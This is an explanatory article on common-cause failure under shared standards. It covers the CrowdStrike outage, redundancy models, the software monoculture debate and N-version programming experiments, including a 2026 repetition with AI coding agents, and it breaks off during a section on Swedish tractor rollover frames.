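# Common control standards for AI systems and robots: when they improve safety and when they make systems fail together

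## Common standards and common-cause failure

Makers of robots and AI agents (AI models that take actions through software tools or a machine) increasingly use common standards for the parts that command, limit and stop their products. A standard is a published specification that many makers follow, either voluntarily or because a law relies on it. Some standards contain a control protocol, the agreed messages and rules an operator uses to direct or stop a machine. Others cover the brakes, sensors and software that bring a machine to a safe condition after a fault, or how its maker must test them.

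A common standard lets every manufacturer use protection that somebody has already tested, but it can also spread one mistake to all their products, which may then fail at once. Engineers call the failure of several systems from one cause a common-cause failure. They worry about it because a backup is no use if it fails for the same reason as the main system. Most of the evidence comes from reactors, airliners, railways and office computers, which have a much longer record of such failures than AI systems do.

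### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, Windows computers around the world began to crash after receiving an update to Falcon, a security program made by the American company CrowdStrike. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number at 8.5 million computers, less than one percent of all Windows machines. The disruption was far out of proportion to that share because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

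CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a list of values that was one item too short. Falcon's sensor, which runs on each computer, compares the computer's activity with patterns that CrowdStrike sends out. In February 2024, a new version of the sensor added a type of pattern with 21 fields, but its code supplied only 20 values to compare. This caused no crashes for five months because every pattern of that type, in testing and in the field, had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the sensor never read the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a pattern without that wildcard. The sensor read past the end of the list, which crashed the whole computer because this part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

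CrowdStrike's program for checking patterns before release passed the faulty one. The program and the pattern used the same definition with 21 fields, so both contained the same wrong assumption.

The company sent out the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. *The 21st Field* (Tokar, 2026) points out that the outage lasted longer than those 78 minutes, since computers that had already crashed did not recover when the file was withdrawn. According to CrowdStrike, about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July. Computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected because, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains, they do not use the file.

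CrowdStrike then changed how it releases patterns. A new pattern now goes to a small trial group, then to larger and larger rings of computers. At each ring, engineers wait and monitor the incoming data before expanding the release, and they can roll the pattern back. Customers can also choose where and when to take these updates. A year later, the practice had spread to competitors. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) required security companies in the company's partner programme to release updates gradually, in rings and with monitoring.

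Staged rollouts leave the last ring unprotected the longest. Petri's *Microsoft Urges Faster Windows Update Deployment As AI Accelerates Cyberattacks* reports that Microsoft wants administrators to install updates sooner, because AI has shortened the time between a flaw's discovery and its use by attackers. Microsoft still recommends phased rollouts. In DiMolfetta's *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (2026), former security officials say that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime.

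### What systems can share

The computers that crashed had different owners and did different jobs, but they shared an implementation (the software or hardware that does a task) and a supplier who could change it on all of them within the hour. A specification, by contrast, is the document that sets out what the system must do. Many implementations can follow one specification, and a fault in one need not appear in the others.

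In practice, a standard that is too hard to implement can lead to a shared implementation that nobody planned. In *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, the security specialist Geer (2004) discussed SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment that attackers had exploited the year before. He blamed the notation underneath it, ASN.1, while some people took the attacks as proof that a shared protocol is itself dangerous. ASN.1 was so complicated that hardly anyone wanted to write software to process it, so almost everyone ended up relying on the same piece of code.

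A specification can also contain an error. Every manufacturer that follows it correctly then builds in the same defect, even if their teams work separately. Repairs also take longer, because someone has to correct the specification before manufacturers can change their products.

Some kinds of sharing are harder to see from the outside:

- Products with unrelated code may depend on one supplier. When Microsoft 365, the online office suite, suffered an outage in November 2026, the advice to technology managers from Gross (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage underscores enterprise resiliency issues*, was to use a diversity of providers.
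- Products of different design may have passed the same test. Whatever the test leaves out, all of them may get wrong, as CrowdStrike's checker left out the possibility that the definition was false.
- AI products from competing companies may run on one foundation model, a large AI model on which many makers build. They can then make the same errors under different brand names, a problem that researchers study as algorithmic monoculture.

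### What a standard fixes

How similar a standard makes its users depends on what it specifies. Imaginary standards for an industrial robot's emergency stop, each specifying a different kind of thing, can illustrate this.

| What the standard fixes | For the emergency stop | What makers still decide | What could fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interface | The message that means "stop", and the reply | All the hardware and software behind the message | Every robot, if strangers can forge the message; otherwise little |
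| A process | The steps for analysing hazards and testing the stop | The stop mechanism itself | Robots whose makers all missed a hazard that the prescribed analysis leaves out |
| A required result | The arm comes to rest within half a second | How to brake the arm | Every robot, in any situation where half a second is too long |
| A design | One particular circuit or program | Very little | Every robot, from any fault in the circuit |

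A design standard makes products most alike. An interface standard makes them alike only where they connect to other systems, and it also lets an owner replace one maker's product with another's. Products built under the same process standard may look completely different and still have the same gap, because their makers all asked the same questions about them.

Real standards mix these kinds. IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for functional safety, the design of control systems that bring a machine to a safe state when something fails. Most of it prescribes a process, from the first hazard analysis to decommissioning, but it also sets numerical limits on how often a safety function may fail.

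### The benefits claimed for standards

Supporters of standards argue that a thousand users running one design find its faults sooner than if each ran a private one, and that its maker can afford to spend more on getting it right. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, the cryptographer Schneier (2010) similarly argues that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two run by less expert administrators. He adds that an organisation running two systems would need much more expertise and money, though not quite double.

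A network requires interoperability, because computers that exchange data have to agree on formats and protocols. As Schneier remarks, nobody can be too different from everyone else on the internet and still be on it. The equivalent for robots is a stop command that works on every robot in the building, whoever made it. Common standards also let inspectors audit competing products on the same points, so buyers can compare the results.

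After an accident, a lesson written into a standard reaches makers who had no part in the failure, much as Microsoft used its partner rules to extend CrowdStrike's lesson to other security companies. A shared implementation also allows one search and one repair for everyone, where separate products would each need their own. CrowdStrike corrected the code for all Windows sensors from version 7.11 onwards in a single release, and its engineers also checked every other pattern type, on every platform, for the same mismatch.

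That last benefit holds only if people install the repair, and often they do not. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, noted that the patch against the Slammer worm was already six months old when the worm struck Windows computers. They said that two groups fall behind on patches, ordinary users who do not know how to keep up and operators of critical infrastructure who need their systems to run without interruption and cannot risk a casual update. Geer later cited data from Qualys, a company that scans networks for flaws, showing that patching follows a half-life curve. Half of the remaining unpatched computers get the fix in each interval, so an eighth of the original number are still open to attack after three intervals. Although a common repair is quick to write, it may therefore be slow to arrive, especially at the installations where a failure would do the most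 harm.

### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

To make a machine stop reliably, engineers often give it two channels. Each channel is a complete path from the sensor to the brake and can stop the machine alone. If each fails on demand with probability 0.001 and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

They are seldom quite independent. Both channels may sit in the same hot cabinet, draw on the same power supply or contain relays from the same bad batch. The beta-factor model, which an annex to IEC 61508 applies to hardware, expresses this in a single number. Beta (β) is the fraction of a channel's failures whose cause strikes the other channel as well. If p is the probability that one channel fails, then

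P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the probability that both fail from a common cause, and the second is the probability that they fail together by coincidence. With p = 0.001 and β = 5%, the first is 0.00005 and the second is about 0.0000009. The pair is therefore about fifty times as likely to fail as it would be if all failures were independent, almost entirely because of the common cause.

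If the channels failed independently, adding a third would reduce the probability of failure from one in a million to one in a billion. In the simple beta-factor model, it barely helps, because a cause that disables two channels also disables the third, and the probability stays near 0.00005. Reducing β from 5% to 1%, however, makes the original pair nearly five times less likely to fail. Engineers reduce β by separating the channels physically, using different technologies for them, or having different people maintain them. Under the annex, they score the system on points like these and derive β from the score. The result is partly a judgement, because common-cause failures are too rare in any one plant to measure β directly.

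Software is a harder case because two copies of a program that receive the same input will make the same mistake, so β is close to 1. Relays wear out at different times even when they come from one factory. If a hospital kept a spare Windows server in July 2024 with the same CrowdStrike sensor and the same update, the update would have crashed both the main server and the spare. Geer and colleagues wrote in 2003 that redundancy is a cheap and proven defence against random faults, but that more computers with the same vulnerability cannot help if an attack can reach them all. To protect against such attacks, they recommended deliberately using different designs for the same task, which engineers call design diversity. This lowers β, but not to zero, since experimenters have found that even separately written programs tend to fail on some of the same inputs.

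### One shared design or a hundred separate ones

When one machine has two channels, the aim is to keep at least one working. The choice between shared and separate designs is less obvious for a whole industry, because a shared design may be better than the separate ones it replaces.

If a hundred operators each use their own independent design, and each design has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, one operator fails per year on average. No operator fails in about 37 years out of a hundred. Five or more fail in the same year about once in 300 years, and the chance that ten or more fail in a given year is below one in ten million.

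If all hundred instead share one design, and pooled testing has cut its yearly chance of failure to 0.2%, the average drops to 0.2 failures a year, a fifth of what it was. But all hundred now fail at the same time, once every 500 years on average.

| | Separate designs | One shared design |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given operator fails in a year | 1% | 0.2% |
| Average number of failures per year | 1 | 0.2 |
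| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 0.2% |
| Chance that all hundred fail | practically zero | 0.2% |

Which is better depends on how much worse it is to fail together. If one isolated failure does 1 unit of harm and a simultaneous failure of all hundred does H, separate designs cause about 1 unit of harm a year on average, and the shared design causes 0.002 × H. The two are equal when H is 500. If harms merely add up, H is 100 and the shared design is five times better. The shared design becomes worse when a hundred simultaneous failures do more than five times as much harm as a hundred isolated ones. This threshold of five is the ratio between the two failure rates, 1% and 0.2%, so a standard that reduces failures more can justify more concentration of risk, and one that doesn't reduce them concentrates risk without any benefit.

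If robot lawnmowers occasionally fail to stop, a hundred injuries on one day are about as bad as a hundred over ten years, so owners should want the design that injures the fewest people. Hospital computer failures are worse when they happen together. Ambulances can go to the next hospital when one hospital's computers fail, but they have nowhere nearby to go if every hospital in the region fails at once. Simultaneous failures also take longer to repair, since a firm with enough technicians to restore one site a day needs more than three months to restore a hundred.

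Attackers change this arithmetic because they choose what to work on. A flaw in the shared design can be used against a hundred victims, so attackers will look harder for it, and the 0.2% figure may rise. Geer compared attackers to predators, which need less skill when they have to know only one kind of prey.

There are options between one design and a hundred. If half the operators use one design and half use another, and each design has an independent 0.2% chance of failure, the chance that every operator fails falls from one in 500 with a single design to one in 250,000. The chance that at least half fail roughly doubles, to 0.4%. This is a good tradeoff where the working half can carry the other half's load. It is less good if the two design teams have to share one testing budget and both designs end up worse.

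Staged release is a cheaper compromise in which everyone keeps the same design, but a few operators get each new version first. It works against faults that appear immediately, such as CrowdStrike's crash, which the first few operators would have seen. It doesn't help when a fault is dormant, as the defect behind that crash had been. The sensors had been missing the 21st value since February, and several deployments had gone out without triggering the fault.

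### The software monoculture debate

The argument over these trade-offs in computing goes back to the worms of the early 2000s, programs that copied themselves from one Windows computer to the next. One of them, Blaster, infected more than 1.4 million systems in less than a month in 2003, according to *Risks of Monoculture*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*. In September of that year, the Computer & Communications Industry Association published *CyberInsecurity*, the report by Geer, Schneier and five other specialists. The association had campaigned against Microsoft's dominance in antitrust proceedings, but it stressed that the specialists had reached their conclusions independently.

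The report borrowed the word monoculture from farming to describe a population of systems so alike that one fault or attack can affect most of them. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer gives probable credit for the term to the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest, who had used it in 1997. Geer and colleagues cited figures showing that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Most of a worm's potential targets in such a population are alike, so it spreads in a cascade that redundancy cannot stop.

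Their main remedy was to limit any one operating system to half of the installed base in a government or a critical industry. They also demanded published interfaces, so that programs from different makers could work together and outsiders could examine how the programs connected. They thus wanted standards for interfaces and variety in implementations. Even with the 50% limit, one fault could have stopped half the computers in an industry. The networking columnist Bradner (2004) calculated that an organisation using ten unrelated operating systems would expose only about a tenth of its machines to any one flaw, but he thought it nearly impossible to find more than three.

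Geer lost his job at the consulting company @Stake after the report came out (eWeek, *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006). The following summer he debated Scott Charney of Microsoft at a conference in Boston, before a few hundred system administrators and engineers. In a show of hands before and after the debate, most of them preferred a more diverse range of operating systems and web browsers (Krazit, 2004).

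The most quoted critic, the security engineer Marcus Ranum, denied that a monoculture existed. He said his Windows computer differed from his neighbour's in its settings, patches, firewall rules and antivirus files, and he could not imagine every system running the same combination. Geer replied that Ranum was confusing monoculture with cloning. He argued that systems need only share enough vulnerability to pass a critical threshold, even if they are not identical, and that people may notice the threshold only after crossing it. In a mailing-list reply, Ranum (2005) still called the whole concept ridiculous and added that administration becomes vastly more expensive as systems grow more varied.

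By 2010, when Schneier and Ranum revisited the question in a magazine, Schneier had moved somewhat towards Ranum's position. He still thought monoculture was dangerous, but he now saw three weaknesses in the argument he had signed. First, computers are less uniform than potatoes. The Storm worm, for example, infected between one and ten million machines out of more than a billion. Second, diversity costs money and requires expertise. Third, an organisation can afford only two or three varieties, whereas nature has millions, and he thought two or three were little better than one. He preferred to put the effort into protecting existing systems.

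*Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010), by the security research firm Securosis, summarises Ranum's side of the exchange. He argued that attackers had broken into systems every week for fifteen years and the internet still worked. Securosis agreed with his conclusion but gave a different reason, that companies had become much better at restoring systems than at defending them. It also doubted that many small software makers would write safer code than one large one, since the same kinds of error turn up everywhere.

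The 2024 outage supports parts of both arguments. Less than one percent of Windows machines crashed, and most sensors were back online within ten days, which fits what Ranum and Securosis said about variety and recovery. But the variety Ranum described, in firewall rules and local settings, did not protect the machines that CrowdStrike's update reached. Those differences slow down an intruder, but this file came from a supplier the owners had let in. The worldwide percentage was also the wrong measure, because an airline or a hospital was affected by the share of its own computers that went down. Geer and his co-authors were therefore right to set their ceiling industry by industry.

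Their disagreement with Schneier over having two systems instead of one comes largely from considering different kinds of harm. Schneier argues that a network is about as secure as its weakest component, so a second system gives an intruder a second way in. This argument is strong when one break-in is enough to do the damage, as with stolen data or a forged command to a dangerous machine. But if the concern is that everything will stop at once, a second system helps by keeping half of it running.

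## Do independent versions of one specification fail independently?

Design diversity protects a system only if the different designs fail on different inputs. Researchers can test this by asking many people to each write a program from the same specification and counting how often the programs fail on the same inputs. The best-known test used students in the 1980s, and another group repeated it with AI coding agents in 2026.

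### N-version programming

N-version programming builds a reliable system from several versions of the same program. Separate teams write the versions from one specification, without talking to each other. The versions run side by side on the same inputs, and another program, the voter, compares their answers and passes on the majority answer. With three versions, the system still gives the right answer if one is wrong.

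Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, quotes an 1834 article recommending that separate "computers", who were then people, repeat a calculation, preferably by different methods. He began to develop this approach for software in 1975 at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He based it on what he called a fundamental conjecture, that independent programming would greatly reduce the chance of identical faults in two versions.

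If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, a majority vote of three versions fails on only about three inputs in a million. Some supporters concluded that makers could test each version less thoroughly, and a few suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. Others proposed testing two versions against each other and counting an answer as correct whenever they agreed. These proposals depend on independence, because two versions with the same mistake will give the same wrong answer.

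### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the conjecture directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program in Pascal. The task, the Launch Interceptor Program, came from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 simulated radar echoes as points on a plane, checks them against fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove the ambiguities that an earlier experiment with the same task had exposed.

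The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the project with one another. They emailed their questions, and if a question revealed a flaw in the specification, the answer went to everyone. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program so that a common set would not filter out the faults they wanted to count.

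They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared every result with that of a heavily tested reference program. For each input, a program produces 241 true-or-false values, and they counted a failure if any value was wrong or the program crashed. They estimated that a million such unusual radar events would represent about twenty years of real use.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave correct results on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126. At least three programs failed on 704 of the 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of them.

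To judge whether chance could explain the excess, Knight and Leveson used the statistic

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

Here K is the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed, n is the number of inputs, and P is the probability that at least two programs fail on a given input if failures are independent. The result is the number of standard deviations by which K exceeds its expected value. A value above 2.33 rejects independence at the 99% level, and the observed value was 100.51.

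Shared teaching doesn't explain the overlap, since every common fault identified affected programs from both universities. Some of the faults were misunderstandings of geometry or arithmetic. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at the second point is either 180 degrees or zero, and more than one student forgot the zero case. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer after rounding. The student with the most real-time programming experience, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of the common mistakes.

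### The dispute over the method

Avizienis rejected Knight and Leveson's study. He described N-version programming as a rigorous process, with rules to isolate the teams and a protocol for every message they exchange with the coordinators. Knight and Leveson had documented neither, he wrote, so their numbers measured only "their casual programming process and their classroom programmers". He also objected to the word "experiment", because it implies that others could repeat the procedure. He and his former students pointed instead to a study at UCLA in which programmers wrote six versions of an aircraft landing program, each in a different language. Of the 82 faults removed from these versions before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

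Knight and Leveson answered these points one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had printed the specification and described the procedure, so anyone could repeat the work. They had isolated their programmers in the same way as UCLA did, and some of their programmers had also been 3,000 miles apart. They could not compare the UCLA result with their own, because the UCLA study counted identical faults and did not report how often the programs failed together. The two measures differ because quite different faults, in unrelated parts of two programs, can make both fail on the same input.

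The two sides also disagreed about how detailed a specification should be. UCLA's specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms and intermediate results, whereas the Launch Interceptor specification was about six pages long and stated only what the program had to compute. Avizienis and his colleague Michael Lyu took the shorter document as a sign that the task offered little room for diversity. Knight and Leveson argued that UCLA had told its teams so much about how to write the program that their designs were practically the same. Anyone who writes a standard faces the same trade-off, because detail leaves makers fewer gaps to fill wrongly but also leads them to the same algorithms and any errors in them.

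The evidence on independence favours Knight and Leveson. A NASA project at four universities used a method close to UCLA's to produce 20 versions of another program, and these versions did not fail independently either. John Kelly, one of Knight and Leveson's critics, belonged to the group that reported this. It remained possible that a stricter process would make coincident failures rarer, but nobody had yet run a controlled comparison.

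Knight and Leveson warned against reliability figures calculated on the assumption that versions fail independently, especially where lives are at stake, but they did not conclude that N-version programming was useless. Testing cannot easily replace that assumption. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in ten thousand takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. By the same rule, a rate below one in a million takes about 4.6 million tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence at the far lower failure rates expected of life-critical software.

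### Why separate teams fail together

A year before the 1986 paper, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) presented a mathematical model in which independently written programs can fail together because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others.

Imagine all the versions that programmers might write from a specification, and pick one at random. Let θ(x), the difficulty of input x, be the probability that this version fails on x. The derivation takes four steps:

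1. Averaged over all the inputs the program will meet, the probability that one version fails is the mean difficulty, E[θ].
2. On a particular input x, two separately written versions both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). The authors have had no contact, so on this one input their failures really are independent.
3. Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is therefore E[θ²].
4. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

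This gives

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the value if the versions failed independently. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is never negative and is zero only when every input is equally hard. Isolating the teams completely cannot remove this variance, because it comes from the task.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a hard input with probability 0.1 and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If two versions failed independently, the chance of both failing would be one in a million. The actual chance is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, a hundred times as high. When one version fails, the input must be hard, so the other version's chance of failing is 10% instead of 0.1%. In the beta-factor model, this would correspond to a β of about 10%, even though the versions share no hardware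 or code.

Voting still helps in this example, but much less than its supporters hoped. On a hard input, at least two of three versions fail with probability 0.028, so the system's overall probability of failure is 0.00028. A single version is three to four times as likely to fail. If the versions failed independently, a single version would be more than three hundred times as likely to fail as the system.

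Majority voting helps on a hard input when few versions fail on it, because the majority is then usually right. If the share of versions that fail on an input, θ, is above one half, voting makes a failure on that input more likely than using a single version would.

### Forcing the versions to differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the versions come from one population of programmers who work in similar ways. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller asked what happens if a project deliberately uses two different methods, such as different algorithms or programming languages. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the formula becomes

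P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if both methods tend to produce failures on the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, when inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Two versions can then fail together less often than if they failed independently. In the example above, if method A produced failures only on 1% of the inputs and method B only on a completely different 1%, the two versions would never fail together.

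If half of each method's hard inputs are also hard for the other, the chance of joint failure falls only by half, from 0.0001 to 0.00005. To reach the one in a million that independence would give, the methods could share only 1% of their hard inputs. Having one team use a different programming language may not change which inputs are hard, because a geometry problem is much the same in any language.

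*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same formula to a program's author and its reviewer, with θ_B as the probability that the reviewer misses a flaw. To test whether the two are independent, it proposes dividing the share of the author's own flaws that the reviewer misses by the share the reviewer misses among flaws planted by someone else. A ratio above one means that the author and reviewer share some blind spots.

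Diverse software has a good service record. As of 2001, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure attributed to a software design fault in the safety-critical systems that used it. They called this weak evidence, since careful engineers might have done as well by spending the money on a single version.

### The experiment with coding agents

Cost was always the main practical objection to N-version programming, since three versions need three teams. AI coding agents, which write and test programs from a plain-language description, have made extra versions cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) therefore repeats the Knight–Leveson experiment with agents in place of students.

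The researchers gave the agents the original specification, word for word, with fifteen worked examples. They used five agent systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor, with a total of 23 AI models, and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Each of the 69 configurations of agent, model and language got one attempt. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 tests, and 48 did. Most of the other 21 configurations produced no usable program.

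On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs made no errors. The other 21 did not fail independently. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if failures were independent (z = 29.20).

That statistic counts an input once, whether two programs fail on it or twenty, so it doesn't show how concentrated the errors were. Within each of the three languages, exactly 419 inputs caused at least two programs to fail. The published totals fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and two others both failed on another 10. In 1986, by comparison, no input caused more than eight of the 27 students' programs to fail.

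Changing the agent or the language did not remove the overlap in failures. Ron and colleagues examined every pair of programs in which both made errors. The two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 81 of the 146 pairs written in different languages and in 87 of the 158 pairs written by different agents. Codex was the only agent whose accepted programs, 11 in total, made no errors.

Most of the errors came from two of the fifteen conditions, numbers 9 and 14. Both ask whether three points can fit inside a circle of a given radius. The programs should have found the smallest circle that covers the points, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), a circle of radius 5 is enough, but the one through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 8, such a program wrongly reports that the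 points do not fit.

### What voting removed

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and let the majority in each group decide. The average number of failures per million inputs fell to about a third.

| Failures per million inputs | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 387.44 | 130.99 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| 95th percentile | 429 | 419 |
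| 99th percentile | 6,004 | 419 |
| Maximum | 10,469 | 419 |

The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while no voting group of three programs failed more than 419 times. The 95th percentile barely changed, however, because voting removed the errors that one program made alone but left most of the shared ones.

The 18 programs that fail on the same 419 inputs account for these figures. Any group with at least two of these programs fails on all 419 inputs, and there are 5,406 such groups. Another 46 groups contain both programs that share the other 10 errors. The total, 5,452, matches the number of groups in which Ron and colleagues observed any failure.

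An average single program failed 387 times, about 157 times on the 419 shared inputs and about 230 times from other errors, most of them in the one worst program. Voting removed almost all of the 230 failures but only reduced the 157 to 131. Much of the benefit was therefore protection against picking the worst program, which had passed its 200 tests like all the others. Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. That claim is fair for protection against a single bad program, but the method did little about the mistake that most of the faulty programs shared.

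The size of the benefit varied across earlier experiments. The table below gives average failure rates, including those from a 1983 study by Kelly and Avizienis.

| Experiment | Versions | One version | Majority of three | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and Avizienis | 18 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 1.4 times |
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | 18 times |
| NASA, four universities | 20 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 30 times |
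| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 0.00039 | 0.00013 | 3 times |

Knight and Leveson acknowledge that Kelly's inputs may have been unusually difficult, so Kelly's row is hard to compare with the others. The students' programs gained more from voting than the agents' did, because a typical hard input caused only a few of them to fail. Even so, the students' failure rate with voting was nearly forty times the rate of about one in a million expected if their programs had failed independently.

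A system with a safe state can run two versions and enter that state when they disagree. Avizienis describes a pair that shuts down, and Swedish railway engineers in the Gothenburg area built one that turned the signals red. Such a pair gives a wrong answer without warning only if both versions make the same mistake. Pairs drawn at random from the 48 agent-written programs would do so on about 57 inputs in a million, compared with 131 for groups of three. However, the system also stops whenever either version makes an error alone, which an aircraft in flight cannot safely do.

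### Ambiguous requirements and shared mistakes

Shared errors can come from the specification or from the people and agents who read it. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous, but their analysis of the faults suggests that difficulty mattered much more than ambiguity. For example, the requirement behind the circle errors is clear. The programs had to determine whether three points can lie within or on a circle of a given radius, which has only one correct answer for any three points, but they used the wrong geometry.

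Conditions 3 and 10 did contain an ambiguity. Both depend on whether the angle at the middle of three points differs from 180 degrees by more than a set amount. The angle can be measured from either side, for example as 170 or 190 degrees, and the specification's glossary allowed either. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic. But the specification also required programmers to compare numbers to only six significant digits, and with that rounding the two measurements can give different answers in borderline cases. Some programs written with Google's Gemini measured the angle from the opposite side to the reference program, so they counted as wrong although they had followed the specification.

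Knight and Leveson wrote in 1986 that, in their opinion, none of the common faults they studied involved an ambiguity in the specification. Yet the specification had contained the angle problem all along, despite two rounds of use and a deliberate attempt to remove such flaws.

The two kinds of error need different repairs. When a specification allows two readings, only its publisher can settle which one is right. Until then, a vote among versions shows which reading is more popular. When programmers get a clear requirement wrong, the specification is still correct, but the publisher can help by adding a warning or a test case. One test with a long, flat triangle and a suitable radius would have exposed the circle error in all 18 programs. The 200 random tests missed it because it affected only about one input in 2,400.

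### Results on other problems

The 1986 and 2026 experiments both used a single specification, which was unusually geometrical. The 2026 repetition also ran each configuration only once, so another run might have produced different counts. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used a much wider set of tasks. They had twelve AI models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, and discarded the solutions that failed three basic tests.

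On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, about 72% did. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible with independent failures. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Mixing programming languages helped a little, and changing the wording of the request made almost no difference.

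Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 of the faulty programs by hand. Some that failed on different inputs contained the same error, so comparing only the outputs would have overestimated the programs' diversity. For one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, most of which came from relying on overall totals, such as the size of a grid, instead of how the values were arranged on it.

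The study is limited to short contest problems, and it excluded those that nearly all programs solved or nearly all failed. It also excluded the largest models of the time, and newer models will make fewer errors. Its measure of independence treats all tests within a group as equally difficult, so some of the overlap it found comes from the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. The cause of the overlap doesn't matter to someone who relies on the vote, because the system fails either way.

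Neither set of results shows that three versions are better than one good version. On the contest problems, the best pairing of two models reached a reliability of 0.97, while the stronger of the two reached 0.98 alone. In the Launch Interceptor experiment, any of the 11 Codex programs would have outperformed the average group of three. But it is hard to know in advance which program to trust, since all 48 had passed the same kind of acceptance test.

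## Tractors, reactors and airliners built to common designs

In farming, power generation and aviation, fleets of machines have followed one requirement or one design for decades, and we can count the benefits and failures from official records. Sweden required protective frames on tractors but let makers design their own. The French electricity company EDF built its reactors in a few standard series, and Airbus fits the same types of flight-control computer to every A320 airliner.

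### Protective frames on Swedish tractors

A tractor that overturns can crush its driver. A rollover protective structure, a strong frame or cab around the seat, leaves the driver enough space to survive. *Sweden's Thirty-year Experience with Tractor Rollovers* (Springfeldt, Thorson and Lee, 1998) traces the idea to the 1920s, when overturning became a common accident and some owners fitted home-made cages. Most drivers did not want them, and voluntary standards did little to change that.

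Sweden made protection compulsory in stages. From July 1959, every new tractor needed a frame. From 1965, any tractor that an employee drove needed one too, whatever its age. New tractors had to have a crush-resistant cab from 1970, and by 1981 the rule covered all tractors. Farmers opposed the rules and received no compensation for the cost, but labour inspectors enforced them.

Between 1957–64 and 1984–90, deaths from overturning fell from 12 to 0.2 a year per 100,000 tractors, or by about 98%. Springfeldt and colleagues also give figures for shorter periods:

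| Period | Tractors with a frame or cab | Deaths per year | Deaths per 100,000 tractors | Expected from frames alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–60 | 6% | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| 1961–65 | 26% | 20 | 9 | 12 |
| 1966–70 | 49% | 9 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| 1971–75 | 68% | 9 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 1976–80 | 80% | 4 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 1981–85 | 88% | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1986–90 | 93% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

The last column is an estimate of what the frames would have achieved if nothing else had changed. It relies on accidents in Nebraska, where investigators separated overturns with a frame from those without one. According to NIOSH, the American institute for workplace safety research, 40% of the 250 people in overturns without a frame died, compared with one of the 61 who had a frame. A frame therefore reduced the risk of death in an overturn by about 96%. If s is the share of tractors with frames, the expected death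 rate is

15 × (1 − 0.96s) / (1 − 0.96 × 0.06)

where 15 is the rate in 1957–60, when 6% of tractors had frames.

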